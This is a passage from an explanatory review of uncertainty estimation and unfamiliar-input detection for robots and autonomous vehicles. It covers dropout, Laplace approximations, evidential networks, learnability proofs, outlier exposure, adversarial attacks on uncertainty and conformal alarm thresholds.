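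All the passes share one set of fitted weights, so they tend to resemble one another more than separately trained networks do. As a result, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), dropout underestimates uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs, and its results depend on the share of units that engineers choose to switch off. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Smith and Gal that dropout can leave a network highly confident in some regions far from any training data. In *U-SEG* (2026), a large study of networks that label every pixel of an image, dropout and similar methods gave useful estimates under many conditions, but not all.

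### Uncertainty in the last layer only

Engineers apply a Laplace approximation to a network they have already trained. The method measures how sharply the training loss rises when a weight moves away from its fitted value. If the loss rises steeply, the data determine the weight precisely. If it hardly rises, many other values would have fitted almost as well, so the method gives that weight a wide bell curve of plausible values. Doing this for every weight takes a lot of computation, so engineers often do it only for the last layer.

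With two classes, the network's single score then has a mean m and a variance v, as in a Gaussian process classifier, and a similar formula gives the approximate probability:

p ≈ sigmoid(m / √(1 + πv/8))

where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). At m = 4, an ordinary network, which in effect has v = 0, gives a probability of 0.98. With v = 10 the probability falls to 0.86, and with v = 100 to 0.65. The sign of m never changes, so the predicted class stays the same and the network loses no accuracy.

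*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proved that this is enough to stop confidence from reaching 1 along a ray. As in a Gaussian process classifier with a linear kernel, the mean and the spread grow together. If m = a and v = sa² at a distance a, the fraction in the formula levels off at √(8/(πs)). This limits confidence to 0.83 when s = 1 but to 0.994 when s = 0.1, which is too high to protect a car that has to act on very small probabilities.

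In a second paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) addressed this limit by adding a Gaussian process whose variance grows with the cube of the distance from the data. The spread then grows faster than the mean, so confidence far from the data falls all the way to an even split between the classes.

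The last-layer method adds little computing time. In the first paper, an ordinary network took 1.2 seconds to classify the CIFAR-10 test images and the last-layer version took 1.7 seconds, while versions covering all the layers took 100 seconds or more. The last-layer method lowered mean confidence on house numbers from 0.63 to 0.46, but it raised the AUROC only from 0.958 to 0.964, partly because confidence on familiar images also fell. A robot with a well-chosen threshold would therefore have gained little.

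The method also failed in one test of a network trained on handwritten digits. Kristiadi and colleagues multiplied images of random noise by 2,000 to put them far from any real image. The network gave them a mean confidence of 0.999, and the AUROC for telling them apart from real digits was about 0.1, far worse than guessing. In the same test, the CIFAR-10 network had an AUROC of 1, meaning its confidence separated the noise from real images perfectly. The proof covers only two classes, whereas both networks had ten, and even with two classes the limit it sets on confidence can be close to 1.

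Robotics researchers have used SCOD, a score that also comes from the curvature of the loss and needs only one trained network. *ATOM-CBF* (2025), on controlling robots when their measurements are unfamiliar, considers it alongside deep ensembles and cites earlier results in which SCOD often detected unfamiliar inputs at least as well as an ensemble.

### When an unfamiliar input gets familiar features

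A last-layer method estimates uncertainty only from the features, the numbers that the earlier layers compute from the image. Training shapes these features to separate the known classes, and the network can discard any detail that doesn't help with that. For example, a network that has learned to tell vehicles from pedestrians by checking for wheels may give a horse-drawn carriage the same features as a van. Researchers call this feature collapse. Once it has happened, no calculation on the features can show that the carriage is a new kind of object.

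One fix is to constrain the earlier layers so that different images keep different features. Many image networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. Spectral normalisation limits the weights so that g can't stretch the distance between two inputs by more than a factor c. If c is below 1, two inputs a distance d apart leave the block at least (1 − c)d apart, so they can't become identical. The guarantee weakens with depth. At c = 0.5, ten blocks could still shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size.

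Two methods then measure distance or density in these features. The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, so uncertainty rises as features move away from those of the training data. Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. It treats a point far from all of these distributions as epistemically uncertain, and uses the softmax entropy to measure aleatoric uncertainty. Both methods need only one pass per image, which suits a robot, but engineers have to build in the constraint before training. The constraint preserves distance between pixel values, so a familiar street under new lighting may be further from the training images than the same street with a child in dark clothes on it.

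Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, tested whether the constraint works as intended. They took the inputs from 13 real data tables, such as measurements of wine, and generated the values to be predicted from random processes they had chosen. This let them calculate how uncertain a method ought to be about each input, which is impossible with ordinary data. The epistemic estimates of an SNGP variant had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the true values. The correlation was 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also puts a Gaussian process on a network's features but doesn't constrain them.

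Those two methods differ in other ways too, so the researchers added spectral normalisation to eight further methods. In the four that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, the correlation rose by 0.10 to 0.11. A general penalty on large weights, which they used as a control, gave at most half of that gain. Ensembles and dropout did not improve. They estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement between predictions, so this is the expected result if feature collapse is the problem. The experiment used small networks that predict numbers, so the size of the effect in a large image classifier is unknown.

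Training can also make a network's uncertainty estimates worse. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) argues that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class toward that class's centre, makes unfamiliar inputs harder to detect.

### Networks that output evidence

An evidential network tries to get both kinds of uncertainty from a single pass without measuring any distance. For each of K classes it outputs an amount of evidence e(c), which is zero or more. The probabilities and the epistemic uncertainty u follow from the total:

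S = Σ (e(k) + 1), p(c) = (e(c) + 1)/S, u = K/S

With two classes and evidence of 98 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.99 and the uncertainty u is 0.02. Evidence of 49 and 49 gives a probability of 0.5 with the same low u, as for an ambiguous input of a familiar kind. With no evidence, the probability is also 0.5, but u is 1.

Evidential networks appeal to robot engineers because they are fast. *ELLIPSE* uses them for waypoints, and *Invascal* (2026) uses them to label the points measured by a laser scanner. But the training data contain no examples of the inputs on which evidence should be zero. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) cites a 2022 result that two evidential networks can have the same training loss but give different epistemic estimates, so the loss alone can't select the right one. Evidential training can also make the classifier less accurate. When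 *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) used one output layer for both the labels and the evidence, accuracy dropped drastically, and the study had to use a separate layer for each.

### Which methods hold up on changed data?

For years, deep ensembles were the standard method. According to *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities*, Ovadia and colleagues compared the main methods in 2019 on data that differed from the training data, and ensembles consistently did best. Newer comparisons only partly support this result.

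In *probly*, Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) tested many methods on the same image network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In one test, they set aside the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. A single ordinary network was highly competitive, and only some methods beat it. In another test, they mixed in images very unlike the training data, such as close-ups of textures, and deep ensembles clearly beat the single network. Evidential methods were among the worst in both tests. Feng and colleagues had found the same pattern on a smaller scale with a household robot, with a large gain on new kinds of object and a small one on ordinary mistakes. An engineer who uses an ensemble of five networks should therefore expect most of the benefit on inputs unlike the training data.

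How an input differs from the training data also matters. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on the chemical measurements of white wines, then checked whether the epistemic estimates rose for red wines. Red wines as a group lie far from the white wines, so they repeated the test with red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. Those red wines still had unusual combinations of measurements, and a classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours could distinguish them from the white wines with an AUROC of 0.954.

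| Method | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP variant | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Dropout | 0.937 | 0.528 |
| Laplace | 0.933 | 0.424 |
| Evidential | 0.482 | 0.569 |

Once the red wines could no longer be identified by distance, the SNGP variant did little better than guessing. The ensemble did best of the 17 methods, but its AUROC was only 0.67. A good result on one kind of change therefore doesn't show that a method will detect another kind.

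On the data with known uncertainty, the methods' estimates of epistemic uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.69 with the true values. Every method tracked the spread of plausible answers better than it tracked the predictor's expected excess error. This matters because a network can be consistently wrong, for example because it is too simple for the task. Its possible versions then agree with one another, so the estimate stays low.

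Averaging several passes is harder in driving, because a detector outputs a list of boxes around objects instead of one label per image. Each pass gives a slightly different list, so software has to work out which boxes belong to the same object before it can average them. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested this on nuScenes, a set of recordings of crowded traffic scenes. With six passes, both ensembles and dropout were less accurate than methods that need one pass, and their uncertainty estimates were worse and mostly overconfident. Twelve passes were no better. The single-pass methods were the paper's own, so the comparison is not neutral, but the matching problem would affect any robot that averages detections in a crowd.

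### Can a network separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

The two numbers produced by the entropy formula may not measure different things. *Position* describes an ensemble trained on ImageNet whose aleatoric and epistemic estimates were almost perfectly correlated. It also reports that aleatoric estimates were about as good as epistemic ones at detecting unfamiliar inputs, which is what epistemic estimates are supposed to be for.

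A high correlation between the two uncertainty estimates doesn't prove that the split has failed. *Not Just How Much, But Where* argues that if noisy images also tend to be the hard ones to learn, accurate estimates of the two uncertainties will rise and fall together. To tell whether the correlation comes from the images or from a failed split, we would need to know the true values.

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) approximates the true values with images that many people had labelled. One of its data sets has about 50 labels for each of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. If 30 people call an image a cat and 20 call it a dog, even the best possible classifier will disagree with 40% of them, and this part of its error is aleatoric. The researchers call any error beyond that regret, and a good epistemic estimate should predict it. On these images, the true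 aleatoric error and regret had a correlation of 0.87, so an accurate method would produce correlated estimates.

The researchers then looked for data on which splitting the uncertainty could help. They found two sets of images, one of pigs and one of trees, where ranking the images by total error gave a different order from ranking them by regret, so separate estimates should have helped. They measured how far each of 14 methods fell short of the best possible trade-off between total error and regret. Combining both of a method's estimates, with the best possible weights, reduced the typical shortfall by only 4% on one set and 9% on the other, compared with using the better estimate alone.

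The study also ranked the 14 methods by how well they predicted regret and by how well they detected unfamiliar images. On the CIFAR-10 images the two rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.18 for unfamiliar images similar to the training data and 0.04 for very different ones. Retraining the networks gave nearly the same regret ranking (0.93), so the mismatch was not due to chance in training. The regret ranking agreed closely (0.96) with a test of how well each method set aside its own errors. An engineer who picks an estimator by its score on unfamiliar images may therefore pick one that is poor at flagging mistakes on familiar ones.

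Hofman and colleagues found that, on two tabular datasets, choosing examples for a person to label by their total uncertainty gave more useful examples than choosing by epistemic uncertainty alone. Epistemic uncertainty should be the better guide, since it is the only kind that more labels can remove. Most methods did no better on these datasets than an ordinary network given randomly chosen examples.

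*Structurally Separated Uncertainty in Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) cites a proof that when a network outputs only one set of probabilities, no function of those probabilities can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. Ensembles provide more information because they output several sets, and *VOLTA* (2026) cites a 2022 comparison of four methods, including dropout, in which ensembles distinguished the two kinds best. But a robot that relied on this distinction to choose between wiping its lens and requesting new training data could still often choose wrongly.

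## Does high uncertainty pick out unfamiliar inputs?

An uncertainty score computed from a classifier's probabilities measures doubt about which known class fits an input best. Engineers who use it to detect unfamiliar inputs assume that this doubt rises when no class fits. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this assumption is mistaken and that better estimates of the same uncertainty won't solve the problem. Their experiments show that such scores often fail to detect unfamiliar inputs, but part of their argument holds only for some types of model.

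### Dogs that look like trucks

In their simplest test, they trained a small network to tell cars from trucks in CIFAR-10 photographs, then showed it dogs. The network confidently labelled dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as for real trucks. A confidence threshold strict enough to catch these dogs would also stop the robot for a similar share of real trucks.

As with feature collapse, training only requires the network to learn what separates its known classes. If dogs share the features that distinguish trucks from cars, the network will classify them as trucks with low uncertainty.

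Uncertainty can also be high on familiar inputs. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues identified these photographs using labels from human annotators. Several large networks gave them much higher uncertainty scores than other familiar photographs, and the scores separated them from unfamiliar photographs with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

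For a robot, high uncertainty about a familiar input matters less than high confidence about an unfamiliar one, such as a dog in the road when the classifier was never trained on dogs. If a half-hidden shape could be a pedestrian or a post, it is sensible for a self-driving car to slow down, even if it has met thousands of such shapes. A test of unfamiliar-input detection counts high uncertainty about that shape as an error, although it may help the car.

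### Two out of three unfamiliar photographs

Li and colleagues measured how often unfamiliar inputs get low uncertainty from 14 networks that sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They set each threshold to accept 95% of familiar photographs. The unfamiliar ones came from ImageNet-OOD (things outside the 1,000 classes), Textures (close-ups of surfaces), and iNaturalist (wild species).

The networks accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar photographs on average when the score was the highest class probability. They also accepted over 60% on average with entropy and two other scores based on class outputs. On pictures of striped surfaces, every score was close to guessing.

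These averages give equal weight to three collections that no robot will meet in those proportions, so they don't predict a failure rate on the road. They would also be too high if some of the "unfamiliar" photographs showed familiar objects. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) cites a 2023 finding by Bitterwolf and colleagues that over half the images in some widely used collections contained objects from the known classes. However, ImageNet-OOD excludes anything that overlaps with the 1,000 classes, and it gave the worst results of the three.

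Balachandran found another fault in the choice of unfamiliar inputs while testing a detector on a standard collection of documents. The detector had an AUROC of 0.326, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Memos counted as unfamiliar in the test, but the network had trained on memos, and the detector's own examples of familiar documents included them. Retraining without memos raised the AUROC to 0.911. This fault and the one Bitterwolf and colleagues found make detectors look worse than they are, so engineers should check how a test's unfamiliar inputs were chosen before rejecting a method.

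### Whether the features contain the difference

Feature collapse defeats scores based on distance as well as those based on class probabilities. Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They showed it dogs and, instead of using its class probabilities, measured the Mahalanobis distance from each image's features z to the nearest class centre μ:

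d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here Σ describes how widely the familiar features spread in each direction, so a gap adds less to d² in a direction where they vary a lot. For example, a gap of 2 adds 1 to d² where the variance is 4, but 100 where the variance is 0.04.

The distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs almost entirely overlapped those of cats.

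To estimate how much of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images remains in the features of larger networks, the researchers trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns from both kinds of image. A robot can't have an oracle, because its engineers don't know in advance what it will meet. The researchers use the oracle's AUROC as an estimate of the best possible score on those features, and call the gap between that score and 1 irreducible error. On the harder collections, even the oracle couldn't fully separate the familiar images from the unfamiliar ones. For ViT-G/14 DINOv2, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the irreducible error was still over 5% on ImageNet-OOD.

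This test doesn't show that the error it measures is irreducible. The oracle can draw only a flat boundary, and a curved one might separate more of the images. The error also depends on the features of one particular network. A dog is easy to tell from a truck, as Li and colleagues point out, and a network trained for a broader task may learn the difference.

The features often do contain the difference, but a detector built from familiar images alone can't identify which features to use. Li and colleagues kept only the main directions of variation in the features of four networks, choosing the number that worked best for each unfamiliar collection. This raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions chosen to detect ImageNet-OOD made one network worse at detecting Textures and iNaturalist. Combining distance with class probabilities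 helped some networks on Textures but gave no consistent gain elsewhere.

Balachandran's results agree with this. In 19 tests without the memo fault, covering seven datasets, a classifier trained on both familiar and unfamiliar examples had an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted only on familiar examples matched it. *MOOD* (2026), which covers predicting the properties of materials, found both problems. In two of its five tasks, a trained classifier reached an AUROC of about 0.60, roughly 0.08 above the average detector's. In the other three, the classifier did no better than guessing, so a better detector would have had little information to use.

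### Modelling the familiar inputs directly

Another approach is to ignore the classes and estimate how common each kind of input is in the training data. An input with a low estimated density would then raise an alarm. Li and colleagues object that rarity isn't the same as coming from somewhere else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is unfamiliar depend on a ratio:

p(x | unfamiliar) / p(x | familiar)

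A model of the familiar inputs supplies only the bottom half.

They illustrate this with one-dimensional readings that follow two bell curves, both with a variance of 1. Familiar readings have a mean of 0 and unfamiliar ones have a mean of 2. A perfect model of the familiar readings rates −2 and +2 as equally suspicious, although nearly all the unfamiliar readings are positive, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below zero, in effect rates higher readings as more suspicious and gets 0.92.

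The same conflict appears in real images. As the researchers made a density model of ImageNet features less accurate, it got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A modern image generator trained on ImageNet was very poor at detecting Textures but reasonably good at detecting iNaturalist. A robot's engineers can't assume that the most accurate model of ordinary streets will be the best at detecting strange ones.

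### Does more familiar data make detection worse?

Li and colleagues also reject epistemic uncertainty for this task, though it seems better suited because it should be high wherever data are missing. They argue that as familiar data accumulate, the set of plausible models shrinks to one, and epistemic uncertainty disappears everywhere, including on unfamiliar inputs. In their experiment, they applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to a network's features for airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, detection got worse and approached that of a single ordinary model.

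Whether this happens depends on the model. Take a straight line through zero, f(x) = wx, whose slope w is uncertain, and a Gaussian process with a squared exponential kernel. Give the slope, the Gaussian process and the measurement noise a variance of 1 each, and set the kernel's length scale to 1. If all the training examples are at x = 1, the uncertainty about f is:

| Model | Training examples | Variance at x = 1 | Variance at x = 4 |
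|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Straight line | 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Gaussian process | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian process | 1,000 | 0.001 | 1.0 |

For the straight line, examples at x = 1 determine the slope, and the slope determines f everywhere. For the Gaussian process, they reveal almost nothing about x = 4. D'Angelo and Henning give the general formula for its variance at a new input x*:

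σ²(x*) = k(x*, x*) − Σ βᵢ k(x*, xᵢ)

The first term is the variance before training, which is the same everywhere for this kernel. The sum is the reduction due to the training examples xᵢ, with weights βᵢ that depend on the data and on x*. When x* is far from every training example, the similarities k(x*, xᵢ) approach zero, and so does the reduction, however many examples there are.

So familiar data do not always remove epistemic uncertainty everywhere. Young's hidden bit is another example, because no amount of data from the first region reveals it. Familiar data do remove the uncertainty in models such as the straight line, where they eventually determine every parameter that matters elsewhere. The last-layer method is close to this case because it has a fixed number of weights and treats the features as known.

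Ordinary neural networks don't automatically behave like this Gaussian process. D'Angelo and Henning studied extremely wide ReLU networks, for which they could average over all plausible models exactly. The variance before training was not constant, and they could not relate the kernel to distance. When they trained such a network on pairs of handwritten digits, its highest uncertainty on a familiar digit was much higher than its lowest uncertainty on a picture of clothing. This comparison of extremes shows that the two ranges overlap, but not how often a robot would mistake one kind of input for the other.

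Distance from the training data is also harder to use for images than for one-dimensional inputs. D'Angelo and Henning warn that the link between a Gaussian process's variance and the density of its training data probably breaks down as the number of input dimensions grows. SNGP applies the process to a network's features instead, but this brings back the risk of feature collapse.

### When detection can be learned at all

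These failures concern particular methods. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any method could work. Theirs was the first general theory of when an algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible as examples accumulate, for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs under consideration. The error is

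(1 − α) × (error on familiar inputs) + α × (error on unfamiliar inputs)

where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs the robot will meet.

They proved that detection isn't learnable if every combination is allowed, because some familiar and unfamiliar inputs may look identical. Suppose half of the familiar images are completely white because of fog, and half of the unfamiliar ones are too, because the side of a lorry fills the view. If α is the share of images that are unfamiliar, accepting white images adds 0.5α to the error, and rejecting them adds 0.5(1 − α). The robot should therefore accept them if 1% of images are unfamiliar and reject them if 99% are. It can't tell which case applies from its training images, since they contain no lorries.

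Fang and colleagues extended their proofs in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) and found similar impossibility results for AUROC, even though AUROC doesn't depend on α.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) proved in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that even if unfamiliar inputs are never identical to familiar ones, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. If that share is 10%, the limit is 0.09, barely below the 0.10 error of a robot that never raises an alarm. Any finite set of training examples leaves endless possibilities for what lies between them. An algorithm that guards against all of these has to reject almost every input it wasn't trained on, including most familiar ones.

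Detecting unfamiliar inputs becomes learnable if they always lie at least a distance τ from familiar ones. Garov and Chaudhuri's method draws a ball of radius τ around each training example, accepts anything inside a ball and rejects everything else. Unfamiliar inputs never fall inside a ball, so the robot never wrongly accepts one. The method rejects many familiar inputs at first, but fewer as more training examples fill the gaps between balls.

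These proofs are compatible with good results on benchmarks. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks often have helpful properties, such as a clear separation between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is learnable when the two differ clearly in both content and style, and that no single algorithm will work everywhere. They left open whether it is learnable when unfamiliar inputs closely resemble familiar ones. A robot's most dangerous cases may be of this kind, such as a pedestrian whose outline resembles a traffic sign.

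### Robots in narrow surroundings

The theory is more encouraging for a warehouse robot than for a car. If the familiar inputs all lie within a known distance R of one another, engineers can calculate in advance how many examples Garov and Chaudhuri's method needs. The distance limit applies only to familiar inputs, so an unfamiliar input can be anything that looks different enough from them.

The number of examples needed can still be enormous. If engineers divide each feature's range into ten intervals, two features give 100 combinations to cover and ten features give 10 billion. Narrow surroundings therefore help most when a few measurements describe the robot's situation well. The guarantee also requires a reliable value for τ, which the robot's training data can't provide.

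*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) tests detection in such a setting, a simulated spacecraft landing. It compares eight detectors on nine kinds of disturbance to what the craft senses, how it moves or how its controls respond. Corrupted observations and sudden changes of regime were easy to detect. A stuck actuator was easiest to detect from unusual combinations of position and motion. The detector that did best on changes in the craft's dynamics had a trade-off with delay, and a correct alarm may come too late to prevent a crash.

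According to the benchmark paper, results for delayed observations need careful interpretation, using false alarm rates and comparisons with simple baselines. Even in this small world, no single detector was best for every disturbance. Engineers of a warehouse robot would need to list the faults they expect and test detectors on each one, and they would still have no result for any fault they left out.

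### Teaching the classifier what unfamiliar inputs look like

If familiar data can't show which features matter, engineers can also train the detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs. According to the review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), detectors trained this way tend to do better than others, but they need complete, relevant and accurately labelled data.

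Outlier exposure is a common version. It works like Hein and colleagues' training on random noise, but uses a large and varied set of outliers instead. The total loss is

L = L(familiar) + λ L(outliers)

where λ sets how much the outliers matter. For an outlier, the loss is the average of −log p(c) over all the classes, which is lowest when every class has the same probability. With ten classes, an even split gives a loss of 2.3. A probability of 0.99 on one class, with the rest shared equally, gives 6.1, so training pushes the classifier away from confident answers on outliers.

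The outliers stand in for the unfamiliar inputs a system will meet in use, because, as *AP-OOD* (2026) notes, training examples that fully represent those inputs are hard to find. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. The outliers improved detection on most of the unfamiliar datasets, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from ordinary photographs.

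They also made the classifier less accurate. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on photographs of the same ten classes that came from other sources or had added noise and blur, and it also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. This result comes from one network and one set of outliers, so the size of the loss may differ elsewhere. It fits the conflict between good warnings and good predictions that D'Angelo and Henning described.

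Engineers can instead add an "anything else" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines than to cups or skyscrapers.

This is a harsh test because it has only two known classes and two examples of anything else. Li and colleagues accept that the approach can work if the examples represent what the classifier will encounter, but they consider this unrealistic for driving, where each surprise is different. It is more plausible for a robot that sorts parts on a production line, because its engineers could photograph the tools, packaging and gloves likely to end up among the parts. Those photographs would cover many, but not all, of the likely surprises.

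### Networks that have seen almost everything

Broad pretraining addresses the problem earlier. A network trained on an enormous variety of images may have features for dogs even if its robot only needs to recognise vehicles. Li and colleagues' comparison included such networks, among them CLIP, a vision-language model that learns by matching images with text. The table gives the share of unfamiliar photographs each network accepted in that test, with the highest class probability as the score.

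| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 66% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | 69% | 54% |
| DINOv2 (ViT-G/14) | 56% | 48% |

Pretraining clearly helped, but the best of these networks still accepted about half of the unfamiliar photographs. The test used CLIP's probabilities over ImageNet's classes, so it doesn't cover systems that use language more directly, such as by comparing an image with written descriptions of things outside the known classes.

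Some very good results came from networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the source of the ImageNet-OOD photographs. This pretraining raised their AUROC sharply but barely changed their accuracy on familiar images. It helps a robot if its network has already seen a dog in pretraining, but we can't infer from these results how the network will respond to something that was missing from its pretraining too.

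Accuracy is only a rough guide to which network detects unfamiliar inputs best. Across 54 networks of different designs, Li and colleagues found that the more accurate ones generally did better, though results varied more above about 75% accuracy. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) kept the design fixed and compared 56 versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, using 21 detection methods. Average detection first rose with accuracy and then fell. It fell more for methods based on class outputs than for those based on distances or other statistics of the features. Engineers who retrain a robot's classifier to make it more accurate should therefore retest how well it detects unfamiliar inputs.

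### Inputs altered on purpose

Someone might deliberately exploit the weaknesses of an uncertainty score. In 2022, *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks* showed that changes too small for people to notice could make leading uncertainty methods assign high confidence to unfamiliar images. The attackers had full knowledge of the network, which a stranger on the street would not usually have. The study doesn't establish how easily someone could do the same to a moving robot through its camera.

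An attacker can manipulate a classifier's uncertainty without changing its answer. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) considered attackers who want only to change the uncertainty, whether or not the answer is correct. They did so more effectively than attackers who also tried to cause a wrong answer. The study covered both classifiers and networks that label every pixel. Lowering a robot's uncertainty could prevent an alarm, while raising it could make the robot stop for no reason or send its operator so many requests that the operator misses real ones.

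High uncertainty has not reliably exposed images altered by attackers. Researchers once assumed that altered images would look more uncertain than genuine ones, but the 2023 study cites earlier work in which attackers easily bypassed this defence by keeping the uncertainty low as well.

*On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) examined adversarial training, in which a network learns from altered images, and identified only one earlier work that had proposed any defence against attacks on uncertainty. It also found that other researchers had attacked only aleatoric estimates from single networks, so ensembles and similar methods had received little testing against such attacks. An ensemble's good record on naturally unfamiliar images is not evidence that it would withstand a deliberate attack.

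## How is the alarm threshold set, and what does it guarantee?

Engineers can calculate the alarm threshold from how serious each possible mistake would be, or set it using scores recorded in past runs. The second method comes with a mathematical guarantee, but it covers less than it seems to.

### Declining to answer

A classifier with a reject option can decline to answer instead of always naming a class. C. K. Chow worked out when it should do so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c, which for a robot is the cost of an alarm. If the most likely class has probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. The classifier should therefore

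answer only when p > 1 − c

In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the classifier answers whenever p is above 0.8, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

With a stricter threshold, the robot acts on fewer inputs but should make fewer mistakes on them. For example, the invented classifier A made all 20 of its errors on the 50 scenes where its probability was 0.4 or 0.6. If the robot declined to act on those scenes, it could act on the other 950 without a mistake. A threshold would not help with classifier B, because it was equally confident about every scene.

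*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule gives the best possible trade-off only if the probabilities are correct. For probabilities that contain errors, it proposes a separate threshold for each class. A car could then require more confidence for "clear road" than for "pedestrian".

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes declining an input because it is ambiguous from declining it because it is unlike the training data. Chow's rule declines an unfamiliar input only if p happens to be low.

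### Setting the threshold from past runs

Conformal prediction sets a threshold without assuming that the classifier's probabilities are right. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version for detecting unusual inputs:

1. Record n uncertainty scores while the robot works normally, using data that played no part in training.
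2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose α, the highest acceptable rate of false alarms.
4. Use the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the threshold, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.

A new normal case then raises an alarm with probability at most α. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the recorded cases and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, and at most a fraction α of those places are above the threshold.

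Suppose a robot has 20 recorded runs with one score each. For α = 10%, 21 × 0.9 is 18.9, which rounds up to 19, so the threshold is the 19th smallest score. A new normal run exceeds it only if its score ranks 20th or 21st among all 21, which has a probability of 2/21, or about 9.5%. Using the highest of the 20 scores as the threshold lowers this probability to 1/21, or about 4.8%. An α below 1/21 would require a 21st recorded score, so there is no finite threshold and the robot would never raise an alarm.

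For a robot that does 50 tasks a day, a rate of 4.8% permits about 2.4 false alarms a day. To guarantee an average of no more than one a month, or one in 1,500 tasks, engineers would need to calibrate the monitor on at least 1,499 recorded runs, but they calibrate some recent monitors on only 10 to 20.

These rates are also averages over all the sets of runs the engineers might have recorded, but a robot has to rely on the one set they did record. Angelopoulos and Bates give the formula for how much the true rate varies between sets. With 20 runs and α = 10%, about 7% of robots would have a false alarm rate above 20%, or more than ten a day. With 1,000 cases, which they consider enough for most purposes, the rate is typically between 8% and 12%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) offers a stricter method, whose guarantee holds for the particular data the engineers recorded.

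The recorded runs also have to be normal. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) reports that abnormal cases in the reference data often raise the threshold, so the alarm misses more of the cases it should catch. If two of the 20 runs involved an unnoticed fault and had the two highest scores, the 19th score, which sets the threshold, would come from a faulty run. The alarm would then miss any fault with a lower score.

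### Missed alarms need examples of failure

A threshold set on successful runs limits false alarms but not missed failures, because it is calculated without any information about failures. If failures get the same scores as successes, a threshold with a 5% false alarm rate misses 95% of failures. In Li and colleagues' test, thresholds with that false alarm rate missed two thirds of the unfamiliar photographs.

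To limit missed alarms, engineers have to calibrate on failures. *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) does this for a system that warns a driver when another car is about to come too close, and for one that warns when a robot is about to fail to pick up an object. It applies the ranking argument to recorded dangerous cases instead of normal ones, so the probability that a new dangerous case gets no warning is at most ε.

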